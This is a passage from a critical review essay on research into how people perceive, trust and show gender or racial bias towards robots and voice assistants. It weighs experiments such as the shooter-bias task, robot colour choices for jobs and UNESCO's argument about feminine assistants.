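- Neuteboom and de Graaf compared male and female robots on analytical and social tasks. They measured trust in the robot's ability and trust in its morals separately, and found no effect on either.
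- Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel had 120 people do stereotypically male or female academic tasks with a robot. People were more willing to learn with the robot again when its gender did *not* match the task.
- Pfeifer and Lugrin taught 45 women to build a website. The women learned most when a female robot taught them with stereotypically male materials.

So the more direct tests do not show that matching increases trust, and in two of them a mismatch did better on other outcomes. In three 2022 papers that Perugia and Lisy added to their review, however, customers of service robots in places such as hotels and shops tended to prefer female robots or, in one case, robots of their own gender. The outcomes were measures such as satisfaction, comfort and intention to use the robot, so these papers are better evidence about acceptance than about whether customers believed what the robot told them.

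### How good is this evidence?

Many of these experiments were too small to find a modest effect. An experiment that compares two groups of 20 people needs a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a very large effect for a change of voice and name. Small experiments miss many real effects, and the effects they do find tend to look bigger than they are. This is a reason to doubt both the early positive results and the later null ones. In 60% of the papers in the review, the participants were young adults, presumably students, who may not share older people's ideas about which jobs belong to men.

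Two-thirds of the papers used a physical robot, but Perugia and Lisy point out that the main effects came mostly from studies with pictures. This may be because people looking at a picture can judge little except the robot's shape, while people talking to a robot can also judge whether it understands them. If so, studies with pictures exaggerate how much gender matters when people interact with robots. But first impressions can last. Paetzel and colleagues found that people decided within two minutes how warm and competent a robot was and did not change their minds over repeated meetings, though the study was not about gender.

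Researchers often failed to confirm that participants perceived a robot's intended gender. Only 54% of the papers tested this statistically, and 37% did not check at all. Even a successful check can mislead. Ghazali and colleagues found a significant difference between their "male" and "female" robots, which averaged 5.50 and 6.07 on a seven-point scale of masculinity and femininity. Both averages are near the same end, so participants seem to have put the robots in the same category. In another experiment, 73% of participants misidentified the gender of a lowered female voice. If participants don't perceive the intended difference, finding no effect doesn't show that gender is unimportant.

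### Body, personality and faces

In *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini and Guidi (2026) avoided some of these problems. They used an image generator to make a broad-shouldered masculine robot and a feminine one. People in a pre-test rated the masculine robot 6.7 out of 7 for masculinity and the feminine one 1.4, but rated the two almost equally humanlike. The researchers then showed 314 people online one robot each. Some participants also read that the robot was decisive, independent and self-confident, others read that it was gentle, kind and aware of feelings, and the rest read no description.

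For stereotypically male tasks, such as repairing a bike, performing surgery and guarding a home, participants rated a robot with a masculine body as more suitable than one with a feminine body (4.78 against 4.29 out of 7). They also rated a masculine personality as more suitable than a feminine one (4.76 against 4.33). For stereotypically female tasks, such as childcare, therapy and cooking, neither body nor personality made a significant difference.

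Trust did not show the same pattern as suitability. The researchers averaged participants' answers about whether they would trust the robot, like to interact with it and accept its help into one score. Neither the robot's body (p = .787) nor its personality (p = .504) significantly affected this score, nor did a match between the two (p = .550). People's general attitude to AI predicted it much better. A match made the robot seem slightly more humanlike, at around 2.4 or 2.5 instead of 2.1 or 2.2, but all these scores are low.

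These results suggest that people can think a robot looks right for a job without trusting it more. But the trust questions were about the robot in general, not about whether people would trust it to guard their home or look after their child. Grassini and Guidi also tested whether trust depended on the match between body and personality, not between gender and job. They acknowledge that their masculine tasks were more mechanical than their feminine ones, which may explain why the stereotype appeared in only one set. Participants again saw pictures, and the feminine robot had pink accents, so colour could account for part of the difference.

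*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* is a much larger study, with 2,505 participants across two experiments. Participants worked together in an online game to identify a robber. They believed an AI manager would then choose the best player, who would win an extra 50 pence, but the choice was random. They rated the manager before and after learning whether they had won.

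In the first experiment, a short text described the manager as "she", "he" or "the manager", and as either highly competent or less so. The manager's gender had no significant effect on trust, fairness, perceived competence or any other rating. Describing the manager as highly competent did raise the ratings, especially among people who had lost.

In the second experiment, participants saw a face instead. The researchers made the faces by showing 152 other people pairs of faces covered in random visual noise and asking which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. They then averaged the chosen faces. This time, participants trusted managers with feminine-looking faces more than those with masculine-looking ones, and thought them more competent. This is the reverse of what role fit predicts, since people tend to associate management with men.

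The effect was tiny, however. The face's perceived gender accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in trust, while winning or losing accounted for 7.2%. Among the losers, the face's gender had no significant effect on trust.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Because people disagreed about which faces were feminine, the researchers sorted the faces by each participant's own judgement, collected at the end of the experiment, and not by the version the participant had been randomly assigned. Someone who had just won money from a manager and liked that manager might have been more likely to call its face feminine. The text experiment doesn't have this problem, and it found no effect of gender.

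### When the robot makes a mistake

In most of these experiments, the robot worked properly. Trust matters more after a failure, and people may judge the same failure differently depending on what gender they think the robot is.

In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue on philosophical grounds that a robot's gender is likely to change how far people trust it. They start from P. F. Strawson's view that people hold one another responsible through *reactive attitudes* such as resentment, which express a demand that someone has failed to meet. They argue that people easily confuse moral demands with social expectations, so they may resent a woman for not being helpful and accommodating when she has done nothing wrong. If a robot has a female voice and a helper's job, people may bring the same expectations to it and react more harshly when it lets them down.

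One argument is that people want feminine machines to be compliant and blame them more for errors. The paper that makes this argument reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites support only parts of it. Jackson and colleagues found that men liked male robots, but not female ones, when the robots refused morally questionable commands. Mahmood and Huang found that men preferred a voice assistant that apologised for its errors if it had a female voice. These results suggest that people want feminine machines to be compliant, but they don't show that people blame such machines more for errors.

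Hu and colleagues (2022) found that people were more willing to use a service robot when its gender matched the stereotype for its occupation, but this effect reversed when the robot made errors. Perhaps people expect more of a robot that seems made for its job, so they are more disappointed when it fails. If the result holds up, designers who match a robot's gender to its job would make people less forgiving of its mistakes.

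Blame may also become more important as robots do more on their own. Furlough and colleagues found that people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when they thought it was autonomous, but only about as much as environmental factors when they thought it was not. Repeating this experiment with masculine and feminine versions of the same robot would be fairly easy and would test the prediction directly.

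### What a designer gives up

Choosing not to match a robot's gender to its job probably reduces people's trust in it little, if at all, at least if trust means believing that the robot is reliable or taking its advice. Most direct tests found no effect of gender, and the largest recent experiments found either no effect or one that was tiny compared with the effect of whether people liked the result. Spending money on making the robot work better is likely to increase trust more than spending it on choosing the robot's gender.

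People may be slower to accept a robot whose gender doesn't match what they expect for its job, mainly at the start. They think a masculine robot looks more suitable for some jobs, and customers may warm more quickly to a female one at a hotel desk. That could matter to a company whose robot has a few seconds to persuade someone to stop and talk. It should matter less in a hospital or a home, where people have time to find out how well the robot works, though nobody has yet followed matched and mismatched robots for long enough to be sure.

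A robot whose gender doesn't match the stereotype for its job still has a gender. A female security robot, for example, has a clearly female voice. An ambiguous voice may have its own drawbacks. In *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024), people rated products less favourably when the narrator's gender was unclear.

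## Do people carry racial bias over to robots?

Most of the experiments on gender asked people to rate a robot. Ratings are less useful for studying racial bias, because people may hide their bias or be unaware of it. Psychologists therefore often measure how quickly people react, since someone with less than a second to answer has little time to work out which answer looks best.

### The shooter-bias task

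The best-known test of this kind grew out of a police shooting. Bartneck (2019) discusses its origin with the social psychologist Kumar Yogeeswaran in the podcast episode *Robots and Racism*. New York police surrounded Amadou Diallo, a Black immigrant, mistook his wallet for a gun and fired about 40 shots at him. Joshua Correll and colleagues wondered whether the officers would have made the same mistake about a White man, and in 2002 they published a video-game experiment.

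The player takes the part of a police officer. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, describe the timing of a version with robots:

1. The player looks at a fixation point for half a second.
2. Between one and four empty backgrounds appear, for a random length of time, so that the player can't predict when the target will come.
3. A figure appears for 0.85 seconds, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a soda can, a candy bar or a remote control.
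4. The player decides whether to shoot.
5. The game tells the player how they did, and the next round begins.

*Shooter bias* means that players are quicker to shoot an armed man if he is Black and quicker to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he is White. Someone who reacted more slowly to every Black figure would not show this pattern. Addison and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies that supports the general tendency in experiments with pictures of people. Black players show it too, so the game may measure how well people know a stereotype rather than whether they dislike anyone.

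In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018), including Sparrow, the philosopher who argues that robots can have a race, tried the task with robots. Half of their pictures came from Correll's experiment, and the other half showed the robot Nao, recoloured with skin tones from a photograph of women of different races. The American players showed shooter bias towards the dark robots as well as towards Black men. The researchers also asked people what race the robots had. Bartneck told Ackerman (2018), in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, that only 11% chose "Does not apply", although it was the first option.

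The "White" robot in this experiment was the colour of a White person's skin, whereas an ordinary Nao is white plastic. So the experiment doesn't show that people see an ordinary Nao as White, though people often cite it for that.

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that the players had answered questions about Black and White Americans before the game. Such questions can bring a stereotype to mind and so affect what people do next, which psychologists call *priming*. The players also saw Black men and dark robots in the same game, so they could have carried a reaction from one to the other.

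Addison and colleagues removed both problems in a follow-up. They had 106 Americans play with robots only, and asked about race afterwards. The bias still appeared in reaction times (p = .008), but not in the number of mistakes. Players showed only half of the usual pattern. They took longer to spare an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one, but shot armed robots of both colours equally fast.

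The difference was also tiny. Players took about 633 milliseconds to spare a dark robot and 626 to spare a light one, a gap of around 1%. The experiment can detect a gap this small because each player makes many decisions. But nobody has shown that people who hesitate for an extra seven milliseconds in a game will treat a dark robot any worse when they meet one. The gap could also arise because a can or a remote control is harder to see in a dark hand, rather than from racial bias. Addison and colleagues suggest running the task with robots in colours such as blue, green and red, which would help to check this.

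### The brown robot

In a second experiment, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot to the dark and light ones. They used three models, Nao, InMoov and Robosapien, and each of the 312 players saw only one model. The combination of colour and object had no significant effect on reaction times (p = .073) or accuracy. Since the researchers had already ruled out priming, they suspected that the brown robot had removed the bias, and suggested that more diverse robots might reduce racial bias towards robots in general.

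Yogeeswaran offers several explanations in the podcast. A third colour might change what people compare the dark robot with. The brown robot might bring to mind several groups with conflicting stereotypes. Or seeing more variety might make people rely less on groups. Some evidence suggests that the colours became harder to classify. In the first experiment, 47% of participants said the dark robot was Black. In the second, only 28% did, and 22% said it was Latino or Hispanic.

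But it is not clear that the bias disappeared. The second game had only 10 rounds for each combination of colour and object instead of 32, so each player's average was less precise and a seven-millisecond effect could easily be missed. Players who saw Robosapien did show a bias, taking 595 milliseconds to spare the dark version and 586 to spare the light one (p < .001, reported in a footnote). And in experiments with pictures of people, the bias against Black men persisted when researchers added Latino and Asian men to the game. A direct test would randomly assign players to see either two colours or three, in games of the same length.

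### Comments about three androids

Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, studied YouTube comments, which are much closer than reaction times to how people actually treat robots. The videos showed three female *androids*, robots that look very much like people: Bina48, which looks Black, Nadine, which looks White, and Yangyang, which looks Asian.

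They collected 535 comments and were left with 328 after dropping duplicates, irrelevant remarks and comments in other languages, and merging consecutive comments by the same person. Six research assistants who did not know the hypothesis marked each comment as dehumanising or not. A comment counted as dehumanising if it treated the robot as a sexual object, used a racial stereotype, or was hostile or violent. The share of dehumanising comments was 42% for Bina48, 36% for Yangyang and 18% for Nadine.

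Comments about Bina48 were significantly more negative than those about Nadine, but comments about Yangyang were not. Some commenters were enthusiastic about Yangyang and wanted to know whether they could have sex with it.

For comparison, the researchers analysed 349 comments about three women in the same way. They found that 11% of comments about the singer Beyoncé Knowles were dehumanising, compared with 13% for the actor Cameron Diaz and 17% for the model Liu Wen. Each robot received a higher share of dehumanising comments than the woman paired with it. Strait and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, because the women were celebrities and their videos may attract admirers.

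The difference between the robots is also hard to interpret, since there was only one robot of each race. The researchers had little choice, as they knew of only one android that looked Black. But Bina48, Nadine and Yangyang differ in much more than race, including their faces and how they behave on camera, and the videos ran from just over one minute to almost four. Perhaps viewers found Bina48 creepier. The racist comments themselves are hard to explain without racial bias, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap between 42% and 18% is due to race.

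### Experiments that found little or no bias

Ogunyale and colleagues ran their own experiment without asking about stereotypes. They showed 198 people videos of Darwin-Mini, a humanoid robot about 27 centimetres tall, coloured either black or white. The robot acted out happiness, for example by clapping, and anger, for example by pounding its fist into its other hand. Participants said which emotion they saw and how intense it was.

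If people applied the stereotype that Black people are angry to robots, they should have seen more anger in the black robot. The results leaned slightly in this direction, with people recognising the black robot's anger 64% of the time and the white robot's 59% of the time. They rated the intensity of the anger 4.17 out of 5 for the black robot and 4.01 for the white robot, but this difference was not significant (p = .10). There was almost no difference for happiness.

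Ogunyale and colleagues conclude that people judge robots by function when nobody has primed them with a stereotype. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no primed group for comparison. Addison and colleagues then found a bias without priming, so priming probably doesn't explain why the two results differ. More likely, a small black plastic robot doesn't make people think of a Black person, or a rating of anger is too crude to detect an effect as small as the one in the shooter task.

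An average can also hide differences between people. Friederike Eyssel, who did the Flobi experiment on hair length, describes another study in Bartneck's podcast. White Americans saw a robot with either lighter or darker skin and judged how well it could plan and feel. Overall, they rated the two versions the same. But Eyssel's team had measured prejudice against African Americans, and highly prejudiced participants rated the darker robot differently from participants with little prejudice. Eyssel says that without that measure, the researchers would have concluded that nothing was happening.

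In *A Kind Apart*, Banks and Koban (2022) varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits. These had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it, according to Scientific American. Participants stereotyped it as a robot instead. This is compatible with the shooter task results if a dark robot briefly brings a racial association to mind, which people set aside once they have time to think about what they are looking at. If so, racial bias should matter most in quick decisions.

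### Choosing a robot for a job

The largest recent study found an effect when people chose a robot for a workplace, which is not a quick decision. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) reports two online experiments with 1,038 Americans, about a quarter each Black, Latino, White and Asian.

In the first experiment, 421 participants each saw pictures of a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field. The pictures showed no people, and the descriptions did not mention race. For each workplace, participants chose one of six robots that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones, which the researchers took from a database of face photographs and labelled light, medium, brown and dark. The other two were silver and teal.

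The researchers also used five robot designs, from an immobile machine without limbs to a robot with a full human outline. Each participant saw only one design. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each colour.

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Sports field | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 |
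| Home tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 |

About half of the choices were silver or teal, though these were only two of the six colours. Among the skin tones, participants preferred dark robots for construction and sport, and light robots for tutoring and hospitals. They were more than six times as likely to choose a light robot for the hospital as a dark one.

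He and colleagues confirmed this with a regression that took account of participants' age, gender, race and attitudes. They reported the results as *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of something in two situations. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Compared with the construction site, the odds of choosing a light robot were 4.4 times as high for the hospital and 5.0 times as high for tutoring. The odds of choosing a dark robot were 0.12 times as high for the hospital and 0.26 times as high for tutoring. All four results were highly significant (p < .001). Sport did not differ significantly from construction.

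Only 17% of White participants chose a light robot for the hospital, compared with 21% of Black, 36% of Latino and 38% of Asian participants. White participants were also the most likely to choose a dark robot for the hospital, though only 9% did. They may have been more worried than others about looking prejudiced. A simple preference for one's own group doesn't explain these results, and deciding whether a robot should look like its user requires other evidence.

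### Were people really "nearly six times" more likely to match?

The second experiment, with 617 new participants, added a human worker to each picture. Each participant saw two workers who fitted an American stereotype about race and jobs, and two who did not. The stereotypical workers were a Latino construction worker, a White hospital worker, an Asian tutor and a Black athlete. The others were a White construction worker, a Latino hospital worker, a Black tutor and an Asian athlete.

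He and colleagues counted a choice as a match if the robot's colour corresponded to the worker's race: light for White, medium for Asian, brown for Latino and dark for Black. Scientific American reports that participants in this experiment were "nearly six times more likely than the first group" to choose a matching robot.

This is wrong in two ways. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 5.93, which compares stereotypical workers with non-stereotypical ones within the second experiment and doesn't involve the first group. And an odds ratio of six doesn't mean six times as likely, although the paper makes the same mistake. *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026), a companion paper about the same experiments, gives the percentages. Participants chose a matching robot 19.2% of the time after seeing a stereotypical worker and 6.9% of the time after seeing a non-stereotypical one, so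 they were about 2.8 times as likely to match.

Even 2.8 overstates the effect of seeing the worker, because the robot colour that matched the worker differed between the two conditions. In the hospital, for example, people already liked light robots but not brown ones, and the light robot matched the stereotypical worker while the brown one matched the non-stereotypical worker.

In the first experiment, people chose colours with no worker to match. Averaged over the four workplaces, 17.3% of their choices would have matched the stereotypical workers, and 7.8% would have matched the non-stereotypical ones. When people saw a stereotypical worker, the share of matching choices was slightly higher, at about 19%. When they saw a non-stereotypical worker, it was slightly lower, at about 7%. With this many participants, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

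The paper describes larger changes in particular workplaces. For example, people chose more dark robots for the sports field after seeing a Black athlete. These changes may be real, but the paper's regression doesn't test them against the first experiment. On average, seeing a human worker seems to have made little difference. The more important finding is that people already preferred certain colours in certain workplaces before anyone saw a worker.

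The two papers also differ on what participants saw. The companion paper's methods section lists the non-stereotypical workers as Black in the hospital and Latino in tutoring, the reverse of the first paper. But the companion paper's discussion of its hospital results describes a Latino worker and brown robots, so the first paper's version is probably correct.

### Race, dirt or durability?

After each choice, participants explained it in their own words, which gave He and colleagues 4,146 answers. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and on a sample of 100, its categories matched the researchers' consensus 83% of the time.

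- **Function:** 52.2% of answers said that the colour suited the job, for example because it was easy to see or looked professional.
- **Feeling:** 22.0% said that the robot looked friendly, calming or engaging.
- **Preference:** 14.5% said that the participant just liked the colour or had picked at random.
- **Machine-like appearance:** 10.2% said, for example, that a robot should look like metal or should not have a race.
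- **Identity:** 1.2%, or 48 answers, mentioned who usually does the job or said that the robot resembled the participant.

One of the few participants who mentioned race chose a dark robot for the sports field "because most athletes... are black". A participant who chose a dark robot for the construction site said the colour would show less dirt, and one who chose a light robot for the hospital said white "looks cleaner".

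He and colleagues suspect that many of the practical reasons people gave are rationalisations, produced after a stereotype had already guided their choice. They may be right, since psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about why they chose something. But the answers alone can't establish this. If mentioning race counts as evidence of bias and giving a practical reason counts as evidence of hidden bias, no answer could count against the theory. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these motives and did not measure them.

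Cleanliness alone does not explain the choices well. Only 6.8% of the answers about the hospital mentioned it, while 29.7% said the robot looked approachable and 29.0% said it looked professional. Participants also preferred light robots for tutoring almost as much as for the hospital, although a tutor does not need to be sterile.

A broader theory about colour explains the choices better. The companion paper cites marketing research by Hagtvedt, who found that people think dark products are more durable and light ones easier to use. This would predict dark robots for construction and sport and light robots for hospitals and tutoring, which is what participants chose. The theory would also apply to products that don't look human, such as suitcases.

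One way to separate race from colour is to check whether the pattern grows stronger as robots become more humanlike. People are unlikely to see race in a machine without limbs, but they might see it in one with a human body. He et al. expected a stronger effect for humanlike robots but did not find it. In the second experiment, people matched stereotypical workers more often than other workers, and the robot's design made no significant difference to the size of that gap. This is some evidence for the theory about colour.

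However, participants seemed to notice race more in humanlike robots. The share who gave neutrality as a reason, for example by saying that a robot shouldn't have a human skin tone, rose from 2.5% for the least humanlike design to 10.6% for the most humanlike. These people must have recognized a racial choice in order to avoid it.

A better test would add dark and light robots in colours that human skin never has, such as navy and pale blue. If people also sent the navy robots to the construction site and the pale blue ones to the hospital, race would not be needed to explain the pattern. The only non-skin colours in the experiments were silver and a light teal, so they can't show whether this would happen. Race and colour may not be fully separable, since the association of whiteness with cleanliness has a racial history.

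The format of the experiment probably exaggerated the pattern too. Participants had to choose one of six pictures that differed only in colour. A slight preference counted as much as a strong one, and nobody could answer that the colour didn't matter. A hospital buying a robot will care much more about its price and what it can do. The direct questions about a robot's race have a similar weakness. As Bartneck acknowledged to Ackerman, asking what race a robot has suggests that it could have one, even if people are free to say that it doesn't. The shooter task avoids this problem when the questions about race come afterwards.

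If buyers put light robots in hospitals and dark ones on building sites because of dirt, the result will still look like a racial division of labour to anyone who sees race in the robots. But knowing why people chose as they did helps predict what would change their choices. Someone worried about dirt might accept any dark colour, while someone who associates construction with Latino workers might not.

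### Does it happen outside the laboratory, or outside the United States?

Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2, studies how people in Europe and Asia behave around real robots. He told Scientific American that race has not emerged as a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that the experimental findings will hold when researchers move "from images to embodied robots", or from online questionnaires to observation.

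This is a serious objection, because all the studies above used pictures or videos, which may exaggerate the effects of a robot's colour as well as its gender. Still, fieldwork would miss some kinds of bias. An observer can't see a delay of seven milliseconds. If nearly all the robots in public places are white or grey, the observer has few or no dark ones to compare them with. And whoever chooses the colour of a hospital's robot does so in an office, months before an anthropologist could watch patients use it.

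Obadia also objects that the debate relies on American ideas about race, which is true of most of the evidence. The shooter experiments with robots and both experiments by He and colleagues used only American participants. The idea that a construction worker is typically Latino would mean little in Lyon or Osaka, and there is no reason to expect people everywhere to associate the same colours with the same jobs.

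People elsewhere may still favour robots from their own group, even if they define those groups differently. Eyssel describes an experiment in which Germans saw the same picture of a robot. Some read that it had a typically German name and came from Germany, and others read that it had a typically Turkish name and came from a university in Istanbul. Participants rated the "German" robot's mind, abilities and even its design more highly. Eyssel interprets this as favouritism towards their own group, but they may also have rated it more highly because they thought Germany makes better robots. Giving a Turkish name to a robot described as made in Germany would separate the two explanations.

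## Do gendered robots change how people treat one another?

Low ratings do a robot no harm. If people decide that a robot with a Turkish name is incompetent, or leave obscene comments about a robot with a woman's face, no present robot minds. The ethical worry is mainly about human beings, and people who express it often run together three different claims:

- People stereotype the robot, for example by thinking that a feminine one is suited to childcare.
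- People behave differently towards the robot, for example by insulting it or taking advantage of it.
- People carry that behaviour, or the attitude behind it, over to other people.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. Someone could think a feminine robot belongs in a nursery and still be polite to it, and someone who shouts at Alexa every morning could still treat women well. Most of the ethical case against gendered robots depends on behavior carrying over from robots to people, because that is how real women would be made worse off.

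### How people treat feminine machines

Some evidence suggests that people treat machines differently according to their apparent gender. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, a news release from LMU Munich, describes an experiment in which more than 400 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate, and a player does best by refusing to cooperate with a partner who does. People exploited AI partners labelled female, and distrusted those labelled male, about as much as they did human partners with the same labels. If anything, they exploited the "female" AI more than women.

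This suggests that people bring habits from human life to machines. It doesn't show that anything moves in the other direction.

Not all bad behaviour towards feminine machines is a response to their femininity. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) had 40 people do shopping tasks with a mock smart speaker that made mistakes. Men reacted more socially to feminine voices than to masculine ones. But when errors occurred, men interrupted the assistant more often than women did, whatever the gender of its voice.

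Sexual abuse of voice assistants is common enough that companies have noticed it. Robin Labs, which develops assistants for drivers, estimated that at least 5% of interactions were sexually explicit. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the female voice without a comparable figure for male-voiced assistants.

### UNESCO's argument

The best-known version of the carry-over claim comes from *I'd Blush if I Could*, a 2019 report by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The title is the answer that Apple's Siri used to give when a user called it a slut. The argument goes roughly as follows:

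1. The leading voice assistants have female voices, either always or by default.
2. They obey commands however rudely people give them, and they respond to sexual insults with jokes, flirtation or apologies.
3. People use them so often that they come to associate women's voices with serving others and putting up with abuse.
4. People then expect real women to behave like assistants, and penalise those who don't.

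UNESCO had good evidence that the assistants sounded female and were obliging. Anyone could check the voices, and in 2017 the news site Quartz had tested how four assistants responded to verbal harassment. They almost never said the remark was inappropriate, and Siri told users to stop only if they repeated a sexual provocation eight times in a row. Some of these findings were out of date when UNESCO published them. By April 2019, Siri answered a similar insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", but UNESCO thought the new replies were still too weak.

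The evidence that assistants change people's attitudes was much thinner. UNESCO cited Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, who said that the associations people form depend on how often they encounter those associations. It also cited the sociologist Safiya Noble, who called the commands people give to assistants "powerful socialization tools". These are informed opinions about likely effects, not measurements of the effects on people who used an assistant.

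UNESCO's evidence that voice assistants affect behaviour was mostly anecdotal. A parent had blogged that an Amazon Echo was making their child rude, and a writer had explained why she refused to date men who yelled at voice assistants. Her policy might be a good one even if assistants have no effect on behaviour, because men who yell at them may already have had bad tempers.

UNESCO also cited a survey in which about 1% of respondents named Siri or Alexa when asked for a female leader in technology. Only 8.3% said they could name such a leader, half of those gave a name, and a quarter of those who did named an assistant. Some of them may have been joking.

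Advocates often state the conclusion more firmly than this evidence allows. UNESCO's director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, said that the assistants' subservience "influences how people speak to female voices" (UN News, *Are robots sexist?*). The University of Technology Sydney made a similar claim in *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026).

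Researchers tend to be more careful. *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024), a research proposal, suggests only that feminine assistants "might" encourage users to be more dominant towards women. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covered 117 papers collected in 2021 and singled out gender as an under-researched concern. Much of the discussion in those papers was theoretical. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) said research was still needed on whether violence towards robots could perpetuate violence towards people, including gendered violence.

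### A robot that favours men

A few experiments have measured attitudes to people after contact with a robot. In *Implications of AI Bias in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Hitron, Morag Yaar and Erel (2023) had 33 pairs of students, each a man and a woman, debate the regulation of television. The moderator was a small robot that had no human features and couldn't speak. It turned towards whoever was supposed to talk and, at the end, towards the winner. The researchers told the students that the robot had learned from real debates, but it followed one of three scripts. It either gave the man two minutes and the woman 65 seconds and then chose the man, did the reverse, or gave them equal time and declared a tie.

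Afterwards, each student took an *implicit association test*, which uses the speed at which people sort words to measure how strongly they connect two ideas. The students sorted names and traits using two keys. In one part, male names shared a key with leadership words such as "ambitious", and female names with supportive words such as "helpful". In another part, the pairings were swapped, which should slow down someone who associates leadership with men. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

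| Robot's behaviour | Stereotypical pairing | Reversed pairing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the man | 976 | 1,147 | 171 |
| No preference | 1,026 | 1,100 | 73 |
| Favoured the woman | 957 | 926 | −31 |

Compared with the neutral robot, the robot that favoured men more than doubled the difference (p = .04), and the one that favoured women removed it (p = .05).

These are large effects for a debate that lasted about three and a half minutes, but the evidence for them is borderline. Each group had only 22 people, and nobody took the test before the debate. The analysis also appears to treat the 66 students as independent, although each pair shared a debate, and this can make the results look more certain than they are.

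The interview results were similar. When the robot declared a tie, nine of the 22 students thought the man should have won, and two thought the woman should have. When it chose the woman, 14 of the 22 agreed. Only four of the 66 students attributed the robot's behaviour to bias, and all four had seen it favour the woman. Most students who had a biased moderator called it fair, even though one person had spoken for nearly twice as long as the other.

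This robot had essentially no gender, although people often cite this kind of result in arguments about gendered robots. The experiment varied how the robot treated men and women. The students had also just watched a real man talk for longer than a real woman and win, or the reverse, and a human moderator might have affected them just as much. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a robot can change how people think about one another, but not that a female voice does so. Making the moderator perfectly androgynous would not have stopped it from treating men and women unequally.

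### Does a stereotype get stronger each time people see it?

Sim, Brigham and colleagues used a similar test in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, with many more people and an AI image generator instead of a robot. Across three studies, 1,881 participants looked at pictures generated for jobs such as physicist and nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the pictures showed women, then measured how strongly participants associated men with brilliance.

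Participants who saw pictures that fitted the stereotypes showed no more of this bias than those who saw only pictures of things like books and DVDs. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes, with female physicists and male nurses, reduced the bias. Pictures with an even mix of men and women made no significant difference.

Both experiments suggest that people's associations weaken, at least briefly, when a machine contradicts a stereotype. Their results differ on whether the associations strengthen when a machine confirms one. Sim and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their sample was much larger, though looking at pictures is less involving than losing a debate. Sim and colleagues suggest that the bias was already so strong that a little more exposure could not add to it. This seems plausible, since most adults have seen thousands of male scientists in films and textbooks and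 another dozen should make little difference.

If that is right, UNESCO's argument may be weaker for adults than for children. One more feminine assistant may have little effect on an adult who already holds the stereotype. But people presumably learn the stereotype somewhere, and assistants could be part of how children learn it.

Other research on images has come closer to measuring how people treat one another. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who had seen more stereotypical image search results favoured men more in hiring decisions. Testing the carry-over claim requires outcomes like this, so a similar experiment with feminine and masculine robots would be more useful than more ratings of the robots themselves.

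### Robots that answer back

UNESCO had also recommended that assistants discourage sexist abuse. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) tested how young people react when a feminine robot does this. They showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. In the videos, Sara, a robot head with a female face and voice, encouraged two students to study robotics and said that the future was "too important to be left to men". The male student insulted the robot, and in the version for older pupils he added that girls should be in the kitchen.

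Sara gave one of three replies. In the control version, it used Siri's line "I won't respond to that". In the argumentative version, it explained that teams with both men and women make better robots. In the aggressive version, it called him an idiot (or stupid, for the younger pupils) and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls rated the argumentative robot as the most credible and the robot that used Siri's line as the least credible. The reply made no significant difference to boys' ratings. For companies that worry about annoying their customers, this suggests that a feminine robot can be credible without being meek.

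The effect on attitudes was smaller. Before and after the video, pupils rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed that girls find computer science harder than boys do. Among the 41 boys who saw the argumentative robot, average agreement fell from 1.66 to 1.41 (p = .023). Among girls who saw the aggressive robot, support for encouraging girls to study the subject rose from 2.57 to 2.89, but their own interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00.

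The fall in boys' bias is weak evidence. The researchers tested two questions about gender in at least six groups of pupils, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. They also compared each group before and after the video, but did not directly test whether boys changed more after the argument than after Siri's line.

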